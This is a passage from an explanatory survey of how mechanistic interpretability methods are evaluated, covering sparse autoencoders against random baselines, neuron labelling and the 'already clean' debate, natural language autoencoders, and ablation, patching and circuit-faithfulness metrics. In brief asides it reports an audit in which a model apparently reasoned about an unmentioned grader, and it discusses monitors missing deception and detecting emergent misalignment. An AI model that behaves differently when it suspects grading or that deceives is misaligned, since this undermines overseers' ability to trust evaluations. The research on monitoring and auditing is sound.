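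In a second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Reconstruction can be decent despite such poor recovery partly because the most common 9% of features in this distribution account for nearly 60% of all appearances, so ignoring the rare ones adds little error.

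This test is hard because its 20 active features in 100 dimensions are about three times as crowded as the 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions in the main setting of their experiments on a real model. It is also far outside the range in which Arora and colleagues' 2013 algorithm is guaranteed to work, since √n/log n is only about 2 when n is 100. But TopK's near-perfect score shows that the features were recoverable when they were equally common, and the test leaves out the correlations that real features probably have. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. The experiment shows that explained variance can't establish whether a method has recovered the true features, though the 7 to 9% figure may not carry over to language models.

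### Partly random autoencoders

Real activations have no known list of features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. An autoencoder has two parts: an encoder, which decides how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary of directions. They tested three handicaps:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay random while the encoder learns when to use them
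- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points
- a frozen encoder, in which random directions determine what activates each latent, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

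The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, with 73,728 latents per autoencoder. To test interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe 200 latents and then predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. For probing, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as positive sentiment, from only the most relevant latent. For editing, the researchers replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French.

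The paper's headline figures are 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained autoencoders on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Each figure comes from the baseline that did best on that measure, and no single baseline did equally well on all of them. These are the results for the BatchTopK design at layer 12, averaged over three runs:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
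|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability figure comes from a single run with the soft-frozen decoder. The frozen encoder did much worse on that measure, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The probing result casts the most doubt on the usual reading of these scores. Guessing gives 0.50, so the trained autoencoder scored 22 points above chance and one with random directions scored 19 above. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that size alone can inflate the score, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any given concept by chance. The salmon study had a similar problem, but with a search over brain regions instead of latents. The correlations can still be real, however, because a random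 direction through activations that contain information about sentiment will pick up some of it.

The soft-frozen decoder can still partly learn features, so "random" is too strong a word for it. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature it is learning, whereas two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of closely matching an arbitrary feature, but this doesn't exclude partial matches. They also raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 with a new feature. Probing scores then fell to 0.64 and editing scores to 0.68, which are smaller drops than one would expect if the scores depended on finding the right directions.

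The editing score has a separate weakness. It averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score 0 on the first, 1 on the second, and 0.5 overall. Trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at layer 19 of Gemma and in a second model, Llama-3-8B. One frozen autoencoder on Llama explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance on probing, yet still scored 0.485 on editing. In those settings, the score could hardly have distinguished good autoencoders from bad ones.

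Across both models, trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each variant had only three runs, so a non-significant gap is weak evidence that two methods are equal. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not rejecting the method. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure.

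### Blunt instruments

When a trained autoencoder scores about the same as a random baseline, it may have learned little, or the score may be too crude to show what it learned. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found evidence of crude scores in SAEBench, the standard test suite from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing test. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. On single-latent probing, two individual scores had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The gap between the trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder is only 0.03, though it is somewhat more informative than a gap between individual scores because it is averaged over three runs. A newer probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, could detect differences of 0.004.

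Two other SAEBench scores measure the effect of removing selected latents. When Chanin removed 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as training went on, so ranking autoencoders by these scores would put an untrained one above a trained one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a similar failure with an image model. One measure of agreement between latents and human labels dropped for random activations, as it should, but was higher for an untrained autoencoder than for trained ones.

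Repeating the training can reveal differences that these scores miss. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each from a different random start. On average, a latent reappeared with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs. Directions frozen at random would almost never match that closely in a space of hundreds of dimensions, so training does pull latents towards common directions. Removing the latents that reappeared in nearly every run damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many of those that almost never reappeared.

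## Does a description in words match what a component does?

A latent that reappears in every training run still needs a label before researchers can use it to explain what the network does. They usually run the network on a large collection of text, gather the passages where the latent or neuron is most active, and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common. If most of them come from contracts and court rulings, the label might be "legal text".

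Large models have too many components for people to check every label, so researchers automate the scoring too. In simulation, a language model is given only the label and some new text, and predicts how active the component will be on each token. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. If the actual values on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the model predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.97 even though the model wrongly predicted 0 for the last token. A label can therefore score highly by describing only the strongest activations.

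Detection takes less compute, because the model only has to decide whether the component fires (has a clearly nonzero activation) somewhere in a passage. Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the exact tokens where the component fires. The researcher highlights some tokens, and the model judges whether they fit the label. If a component fires only on the word "hereby", the label "legal text" could pass detection but fail fuzzing, because it doesn't pick out that word.

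In 2023 a team at OpenAI used simulation to score labels that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The Alignment Forum discussion *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%, had labels that explained more than half of the variance in their activations. A low score may mean that a neuron has no simple meaning or that GPT-4 described it badly. High scores are not decisive either, since latents from random networks can also score well on automatic measures.

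### What a good score can hide

Take an invented latent with the label "legal text" and a sample of 100,000 passages, 1,000 of them legal. The latent fires on 100 passages, and 90 of those are legal. As a detector of legal text, it has

precision = 90 / 100 = 0.90

recall = 90 / 1,000 = 0.09

The latent is inactive on 91% of the legal passages, so it must respond to something narrower than its label describes, such as clauses that limit liability. Someone who reads only the passages where the latent fires will probably still accept the label.

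Detection can miss this problem. Suppose the test uses 50 passages where the latent fires and 50 random ones where it doesn't, and the judging model answers "active" whenever a passage is legal text. It will classify about 90% of the active passages correctly and about 99% of the inactive ones, because fewer than 1% of the inactive ones are legal text. Its overall accuracy will be about 95%. If the 50 inactive passages were all legal text, the same label would score about 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

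A label can also depend on which texts the researchers used. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. The sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to share one simple concept, but the concept changed when the sentences came from a different dataset. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of English, so its strongest examples may show only part of what the neuron responds to. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list this result among the reasons that researchers moved away from neurons. Labels for learned features can also be too narrow. *The Story So Far* describes a feature labeled "God" that also fired on vaguely religious text and on text with no obvious connection to religion.

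Feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues named in 2024, produces gaps that are harder to notice. Because of it, a latent for words beginning with "e" may fail to fire on "elephant". Suppose the activation for "elephant" is s + a, where s stands for "begins with e", a stands for "elephant", and the two directions are perpendicular and of length 1. With a separate latent for each direction, the usual sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing along s + a gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, so training favours the single latent.

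The first-letter latent then fires on most words beginning with "e" and almost nothing else, and its label looks right on every example where it fires. Researchers would find the words it misses only by testing it on a full list of words beginning with "e". A monitor that relied on a latent for deceptive statements could likewise miss a common form of deception if training had given that form its own latent.

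### The cat and car neuron

The labelling of neurons became a public controversy in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that most neurons have one main meaning and that researchers had failed to see it. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the opposite view. He started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure, and he co-wrote a 2020 paper on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. The paper described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. That neuron became the standard example of polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to unrelated things.

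After looking at the same images again, Cammarata concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face tapers towards a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, other pointed things, such as a pool table's corner or a bullet train's nose, also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. It is still unclear how much of the neuron's response the V shape explains, since the neuron might respond more strongly to a cat than to an equally pointed table corner.

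Cammarata attributes most of these groupings to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects as training continues. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, a network would group unrelated things because they rarely occur together. Cammarata also blames the design of early networks. He found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. After he added later architectural improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

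### What counts as one job

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates in the essay that about 90% of the model's "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that is positive on one topic and negative on an unrelated one counts as two poles with one job each.

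An automated tool judged the contexts in which neurons fired, but it looked only at the text before each activation, so some neurons seemed less consistent than they were. For example, a neuron for the Titanic appeared to respond to unrelated things, but Cammarata found that in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

The percentages also depend on how weak an activation the judge will consider. The Titanic neuron activates more weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines, which Cammarata treats as offshoots of the same job. He says that the result changes with what one views as "one thing", and that he kept a number in the essay because early reviewers wanted one. In small samples that he examined more closely, considering only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, which is a looser standard than having one job.

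The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects changes in both the model and the standard. The OpenAI project required a label to predict a neuron's activations, whereas the new audits test whether the activations have one main theme. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported that Cammarata has gone back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error for 500 neurons is about four percentage points, so most of the uncertainty comes from how the neurons were judged.

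Neel Nanda objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. For example, the inputs that activate the "do it yourself" neuron share a history but no obvious property. Barez and colleagues use a much stricter standard, under which a neuron stands for "blue" if it is strongly active on that word, stays near zero otherwise, and moves the output towards or away from blue when someone manipulates it. The Titanic neuron would fail this standard because it also responds to voyages and steam engines.

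*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning. The unit may fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or resist division into smaller parts. The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". The automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

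Finer distinctions produce higher counts. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to sort a neuron's meanings into clusters, such as causal contexts and prepositional uses. Before a refinement step, it found about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. There is also preliminary evidence that some neurons really mix meanings. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red" and found three polysemantic neurons instead of the dedicated "red" neuron one might expect. A transcoder combined small groups of neurons into features that responded only to red. But for many other neurons, the transcoder's features added nothing useful.

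### The companion paper

Goodfire published the technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results don't directly check the 90% estimate. They defined a neuron's function differently, by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouping its activations into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

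AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways. In one test, a judging model used a description to distinguish random text from passages where the neuron fired, with 95% accuracy. The description of the invented legal-text latent would score about as well, so this result doesn't show that the agents' descriptions are narrow enough.

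Other tests of a description are stricter. In one, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a substitution could repair, but only where the neuron was strongly active. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates a neuron most strongly, but a description could pass both tests and still miss a second, weaker function of the neuron.

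Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activations matter little. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, a full description of those kept for one token in the largest model would be far too long to read.

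The model Goodfire tested is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already grouped similar tokens. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of subnetwork depends much less on what the token is. A labelling study to test the 90% claim is supposed to follow.

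testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a broader worry about the choice of text. One of the original reasons for studying networks' internals was to anticipate bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations, including ones outside the training data. A neuron's description may fit ordinary text well and still be wrong there, much as BERT's neurons seemed to change meaning between datasets. Nanda has a related concern, Hindustan Times reported: researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that the picture is complete.

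### A common cause or a label invented afterwards

Once people have seen a list of examples, they can easily find something the examples share. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay about Cammarata's work, describes an imaginary neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, insulin and several other things. The proposed explanation is that they all come from Italy. This might capture how a model groups things, but Italy produces so much that the label would fit many random lists.

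A label becomes more credible when it predicts something that the list of examples does not. "Made in Italy" implies that the neuron fires on Italian tiles and not on Spanish ones. For the InceptionV1 neuron, the label "V shape" competes with "cats and cars". The neuron fires on the pool table and the bullet train, which favours "V shape" because they are neither cats nor cars. Its failure to fire on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell doesn't help choose between the labels, because both predict it. Photographs of round-faced cats and of cars from the side would be more informative, because the two labels predict different responses to them. Researchers could also draw the same V outline on a cat, a car and a table. If the V were the whole explanation, the neuron would respond about equally to all three.

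Cammarata gives an example from a language model that comes close to this kind of test. A neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings that look meaningless. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words. He is unlikely to have stretched the label to fit these strings, because he couldn't read them until he decoded them.

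An audit of thousands of neurons also needs a null baseline, to show how often the judge finds a single job where there isn't one. Researchers could mix the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons and show them to the judge as if they came from one neuron. Finding one main job in 90% of real neurons would be much less impressive if the judge also found one in 60% of these fakes than if it found one in 5%.

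A small network trained to imitate a larger one is a more natural source of test cases. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of a sparse layer with 8,192. When a neuron in the small layer combines several neurons from the sparse layer, researchers can look up which ones it combines and compare them with the judge's label.

### Models that describe activations in sentences

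Some newer tools describe a single activation vector in whole sentences. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them, such as whether that other model is about to refuse a request. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) groups these oracles with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations without being asked a question.

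A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation vector h into English text, and the reconstructor sees only the text and produces a vector ĥ. Training adjusts both to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖²

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders as using English in place of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The standard score is again explained variance.

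Anthropic's researchers used the method when they audited Claude Opus 4.8 before its release. They found cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Such findings are valuable because they describe something the text doesn't reveal, which also means nobody can check them against the text.

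Training rewards text that lets the reconstructor recover the vector, whether or not the text is true. In an early experiment with a related method, Chalnev found that descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Picking one out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, which a serial number could supply without describing anything. Simple linear probes were also better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* quotes Chalnev's conclusion that the retrieval result mostly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

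The same paper recounts tests by another researcher, Anurin, of publicly released autoencoders. Their explanations mostly summarised the input and relied heavily on quotations that it did not contain. One model's reconstructor could still use explanations from another model's verbaliser, so the text was not simply a private code. But the swap erased the equivalent of 20 to 60% of the autoencoders' gains from reinforcement learning, so part of the meaning apparently depended on conventions between a verbaliser and its own reconstructor.

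A false quotation can still help the reconstructor. If the verbaliser invents the line "the tenant shall pay the landlord", the line still indicates that the input is probably a lease. A description can therefore contain false details and still achieve high explained variance. Researchers can check a detail by changing it and reconstructing the vector again. If replacing "tenant" with "borrower" does not change the error, the score is not evidence that "tenant" is correct.

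Researchers can also test the verbaliser on vectors that did not come from any text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations to form analogies in the style of "king − man + woman". The descriptions mostly named the answer to the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. A tool that only summarised its input text could not do this, because these vectors had no source text.

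Blasi Núñez and colleagues also applied the autoencoders to models that had been trained further. The descriptions could reveal the purpose of that training before the model produced any tokens. The researchers also tested whether the descriptions could detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. The descriptions did better than a baseline that used only the model's outputs, but did not beat the best existing methods.

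*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces tests that are closer to what auditors need. One checks whether the descriptions reveal information that a model recognises but cannot report, another whether they show that a misleading hint caused an error, and a third whether they reveal that a model internally represents having fabricated something. The paper also adds training for factual accuracy to reduce unsupported claims. That training needs claims that someone can check, so it may improve the accuracy of quotations from the prompt more than that of descriptions of hidden thoughts.

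## What does intervening on a component show?

A description can correctly predict when a component is active without showing whether the network's output depends on it. To test this, researchers change the component and measure the output. Nothing else about the run differs, so any change in the output must come from the intervention. Working out what the intervention did is harder, because replacing an activation removes some information and introduces something else.

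### Ablation and patching, step by step

To ablate an attention head, a researcher runs the network on a prompt, then runs it again with the head's activation replaced and every later layer recomputed. On the Mary and John sentence, the usual measure is the logit gap, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If the gap is 3.5 in the normal run and 2.1 with the head ablated, the head accounts for 1.4 of it, at least with that replacement.

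Activation patching needs a second prompt with a different answer. "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to" should end in "John", so suppose its gap is −3.5. The researcher stores the head's activation from the original prompt, inserts it into the run on the altered prompt, and gets a gap of −1.4. The patch has restored this share of the difference:

(−1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 2.1 / 7 = 0.30

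Patching the original activation into the altered run tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer, while patching the altered activation into the original run tests whether the network needs the component's usual signal.

Researchers also choose how much of the network receives the new value. Replacing a head's output affects every later component that reads it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their study of this task. It changes what selected later components receive from the head and keeps the other attention heads on those paths at their original values. This can separate a head's direct effect on the output from effects that pass through other heads.

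### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. Let F(C) be the average score when only the circuit C is intact, F(M) the score of the full model, and F(∅) the score with everything ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this common definition:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0.

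A faithful circuit can be incomplete, meaning that it leaves out parts the network uses for the task. Suppose a network contains two separate mechanisms for a task and either one is enough. A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. A simple test of completeness is to ablate the circuit and apply the same formula to the rest of the network, which should score 0 if the circuit is complete. In this example it scores 1, because the second mechanism still works.

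Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the full model alike, so the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should always be small. The simple test covers only the case where K is the whole circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can try only some of them.

Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. Removing components one at a time is not a fair test, because removing one of two duplicates changes nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore asked whether each component matters once some other set of components is removed.

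Their Mary and John circuit did well on some of these tests and badly on others. Its logit gap was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it reproduced 87% of the gap (they didn't subtract a fully ablated score). Every component changed the score by at least 1% of the original gap in some setting. Incompleteness was small when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But a search that added heads to K one by one to maximize incompleteness found subsets where it reached up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. The circuit and the model behaved very differently in those cases, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of the subsets.

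They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct name's logit. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the complete circuit did, so someone choosing by faithfulness alone would have picked it, even though the random and class-by-class removals showed it was incomplete.

### The replacement changes the score

Suppose a model has a logit gap of 3.5. With one replacement rule, a circuit has a gap of 3.0 and the fully ablated model a gap of 0.5. With another rule, the same circuit has a gap of 2.0 and the fully ablated model a gap of −0.5. The two faithfulness scores are

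(3.0 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.83

(2.0 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.63

The circuit and the model are the same in both calculations.

Such differences arise partly because the replacement can be a value that the component never normally outputs. Suppose a component outputs 9 for one name and 11 for the other, and later layers have adapted to an input of around 10. Setting the output to zero removes the information about the name, but it also shifts the input by 10, which may itself disrupt the later layers. Using the average, 10, removes only the information. But an average can also be a value that never occurs, such as 0 for a component that only outputs −1 or 1. Resampling avoids this problem by using the component's output on another prompt, though that value may never occur together with the rest of the activations.

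Replacement rules also differ in what information they remove. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out that replacing an activation with an average or resampled value keeps information the prompts share, such as that the next word should be a name, while replacing it with zero can destroy that information. Zeros therefore suit a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides on a name, and averages suit one who takes that decision for granted.

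Even a network with a known program can have two correct circuits, depending on how researchers intervene on its connections. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that computes what proportion of the preceding characters are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection breaks the program, but resampling it, which substitutes its value from another input, changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zeroing but not under resampling.

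Miller and colleagues then re-tested the Mary and John circuit. Wang and colleagues had obtained a score of 87% by replacing whole heads with averages at specified token positions, but other reasonable choices gave scores below 0% and above 100%. Ablating individual connections at the specified positions best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described, and it gave a median score well over 100%. Ablating at every position consistently lowered the scores.

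The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. For example, if the model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5, dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 500%, gives about 288%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still often fail to match the model.

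Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that switching between logits and probabilities can change which components look most important. If we consider only the two names, a fall in the logit gap from 6 to 3 lowers the probability of "Mary" from 99.8% to 95.3%, while a fall from 2 to 0 lowers it from 88.1% to 50%. The smaller fall in the logit gap produces the much larger fall in probability.

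Newer circuits are just as sensitive to the replacement rule. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), researchers used resampled values to find circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions. When they tested the circuits with averages instead, one in Gemma-3-1B had a faithfulness score of 0.00 and one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless readers know the replacement rule, and a circuit that does well under several rules has better support than one tested only under the rule used to find it.

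### Testing the explanation as well as the parts

Faithfulness tests a list of components, but an explanation also includes claims about what each component does. *Causal scrubbing*, which the nonprofit Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests those claims. It treats an explanation as a statement about which activations researchers can swap between inputs without changing the network's behaviour.

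Suppose the explanation is that a head encodes only whether the repeated name came first or second. The head's activation on "Mary and John … John" should then be interchangeable with its activation on "Alice and Bob … Bob", since the repeated name comes second in both. The researcher makes such swaps throughout the network, always between inputs that match on the features that are relevant under the explanation. If performance drops, at least one activation carried information that is missing from the explanation.

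Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a network that checks whether brackets balance. The full procedure treats every path through the network separately, which Miller and colleagues note is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. A vague explanation can also pass, because if a researcher claims that a head uses everything about the input, the method allows no swaps that could disprove the claim. Interpreting a result therefore also requires considering how much the explanation rules out.

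Statistical tests address another gap, which is that a faithfulness of 0.87 has no obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on random inputs, the circuit should outscore the full model about half the time. They allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores.
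- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit, which they assume is useless.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. The two from transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The Mary and John circuit failed all three, as did a circuit that makes GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from 1973 to 19" with a later year. They could remove about 20% of the connections from the Mary and John circuit, and about half from the year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

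Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no difference, which can also happen when it uses too few inputs. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real differences.

They also proposed an easier test that compares a circuit with 100 random ones. With their settings, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of them. The Mary and John circuit passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. The test is easy to pass because a small random set will usually break some connection that the task needs. Passing rules out chance, but a circuit can pass even if it is missing important parts or has many useless ones.

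One of Shi and colleagues' results shows how misleading resampling can be. For both the Mary and John circuit and the year circuit, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This is probably because, if every activation comes from the other prompt, the network processes that prompt as usual. Ablating only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts, which can push the output further off. The effect disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead.

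### Checking an attribution graph against the original model

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, need a further check because they describe a substitute for the model. To build this substitute, the researchers replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, whose features are easier to read. They hold attention patterns fixed at their values from one prompt and add error terms to make up for what the transcoders miss. The graph then shows how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

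On that prompt, the substitute matches the model's output exactly, but only because the error terms guarantee it, so the match is no evidence that the model works the way the graph depicts. To test the graph, the researchers raise or lower a group of features in the original model's activations and compare the results with the graph's predictions.

In their best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence for the path than a drop in accuracy would be, since many kinds of damage would stop the model from answering "Austin" but few would make it name the capital of California.

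Such an experiment supports only the path that the researchers perturbed, so the rest of the graph may still be wrong. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why heads attended where they did. In several experiments, the researchers set features to a negative multiple of their normal value rather than zero, so the model may have operated outside its usual range. They reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

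### Backup components can hide a real cause

Ablation can also fail to detect a component that matters. Suppose component A normally supplies the answer, and component B supplies it only if A does not. Ablating A leaves the output unchanged because B takes over, and ablating B leaves it unchanged because A still supplies the answer. A researcher who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

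Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they disabled all the name mover heads, which copy the correct name into the output. The logit gap fell by only 5% because the eight backup heads took over. Only four of these had closely resembled name movers before the ablation. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had trained the model to work with parts missing, but they did not test this. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites later work by McGrath and colleagues that found similar compensation in large language models.

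In the more recent *Circuit Condensation*, researchers trained models further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. On the Mary and John task, removing a model's whole circuit left a median accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.98 after removing the same number of random connections. Yet only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered when the researchers removed them one at a time.

A small effect from ablating one component is weak evidence that the component is unimportant, because another may produce the answer in its place. Researchers have several ways to detect causes hidden like this. They can ablate groups of components, though the number of possible groups is enormous. They can use path patching, which found the name mover heads because it kept the backup heads from reacting. They can also patch activations from the original prompt into a run on the altered one. If two components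 can each produce the answer alone, restoring either will bring it back, even though removing only one has no effect.

### Patching can wake a dormant pathway

The opposite error is more surprising: a patch can change the answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. This can happen when researchers patch only one direction v in the activations. If v has length 1, and p and p′ are the positions of the original and source activations along it, the patch is

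new activation = original activation + (p′ − p)v

Makelov and colleagues built a three-unit network to show the problem. For an input x, the hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output equals x and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

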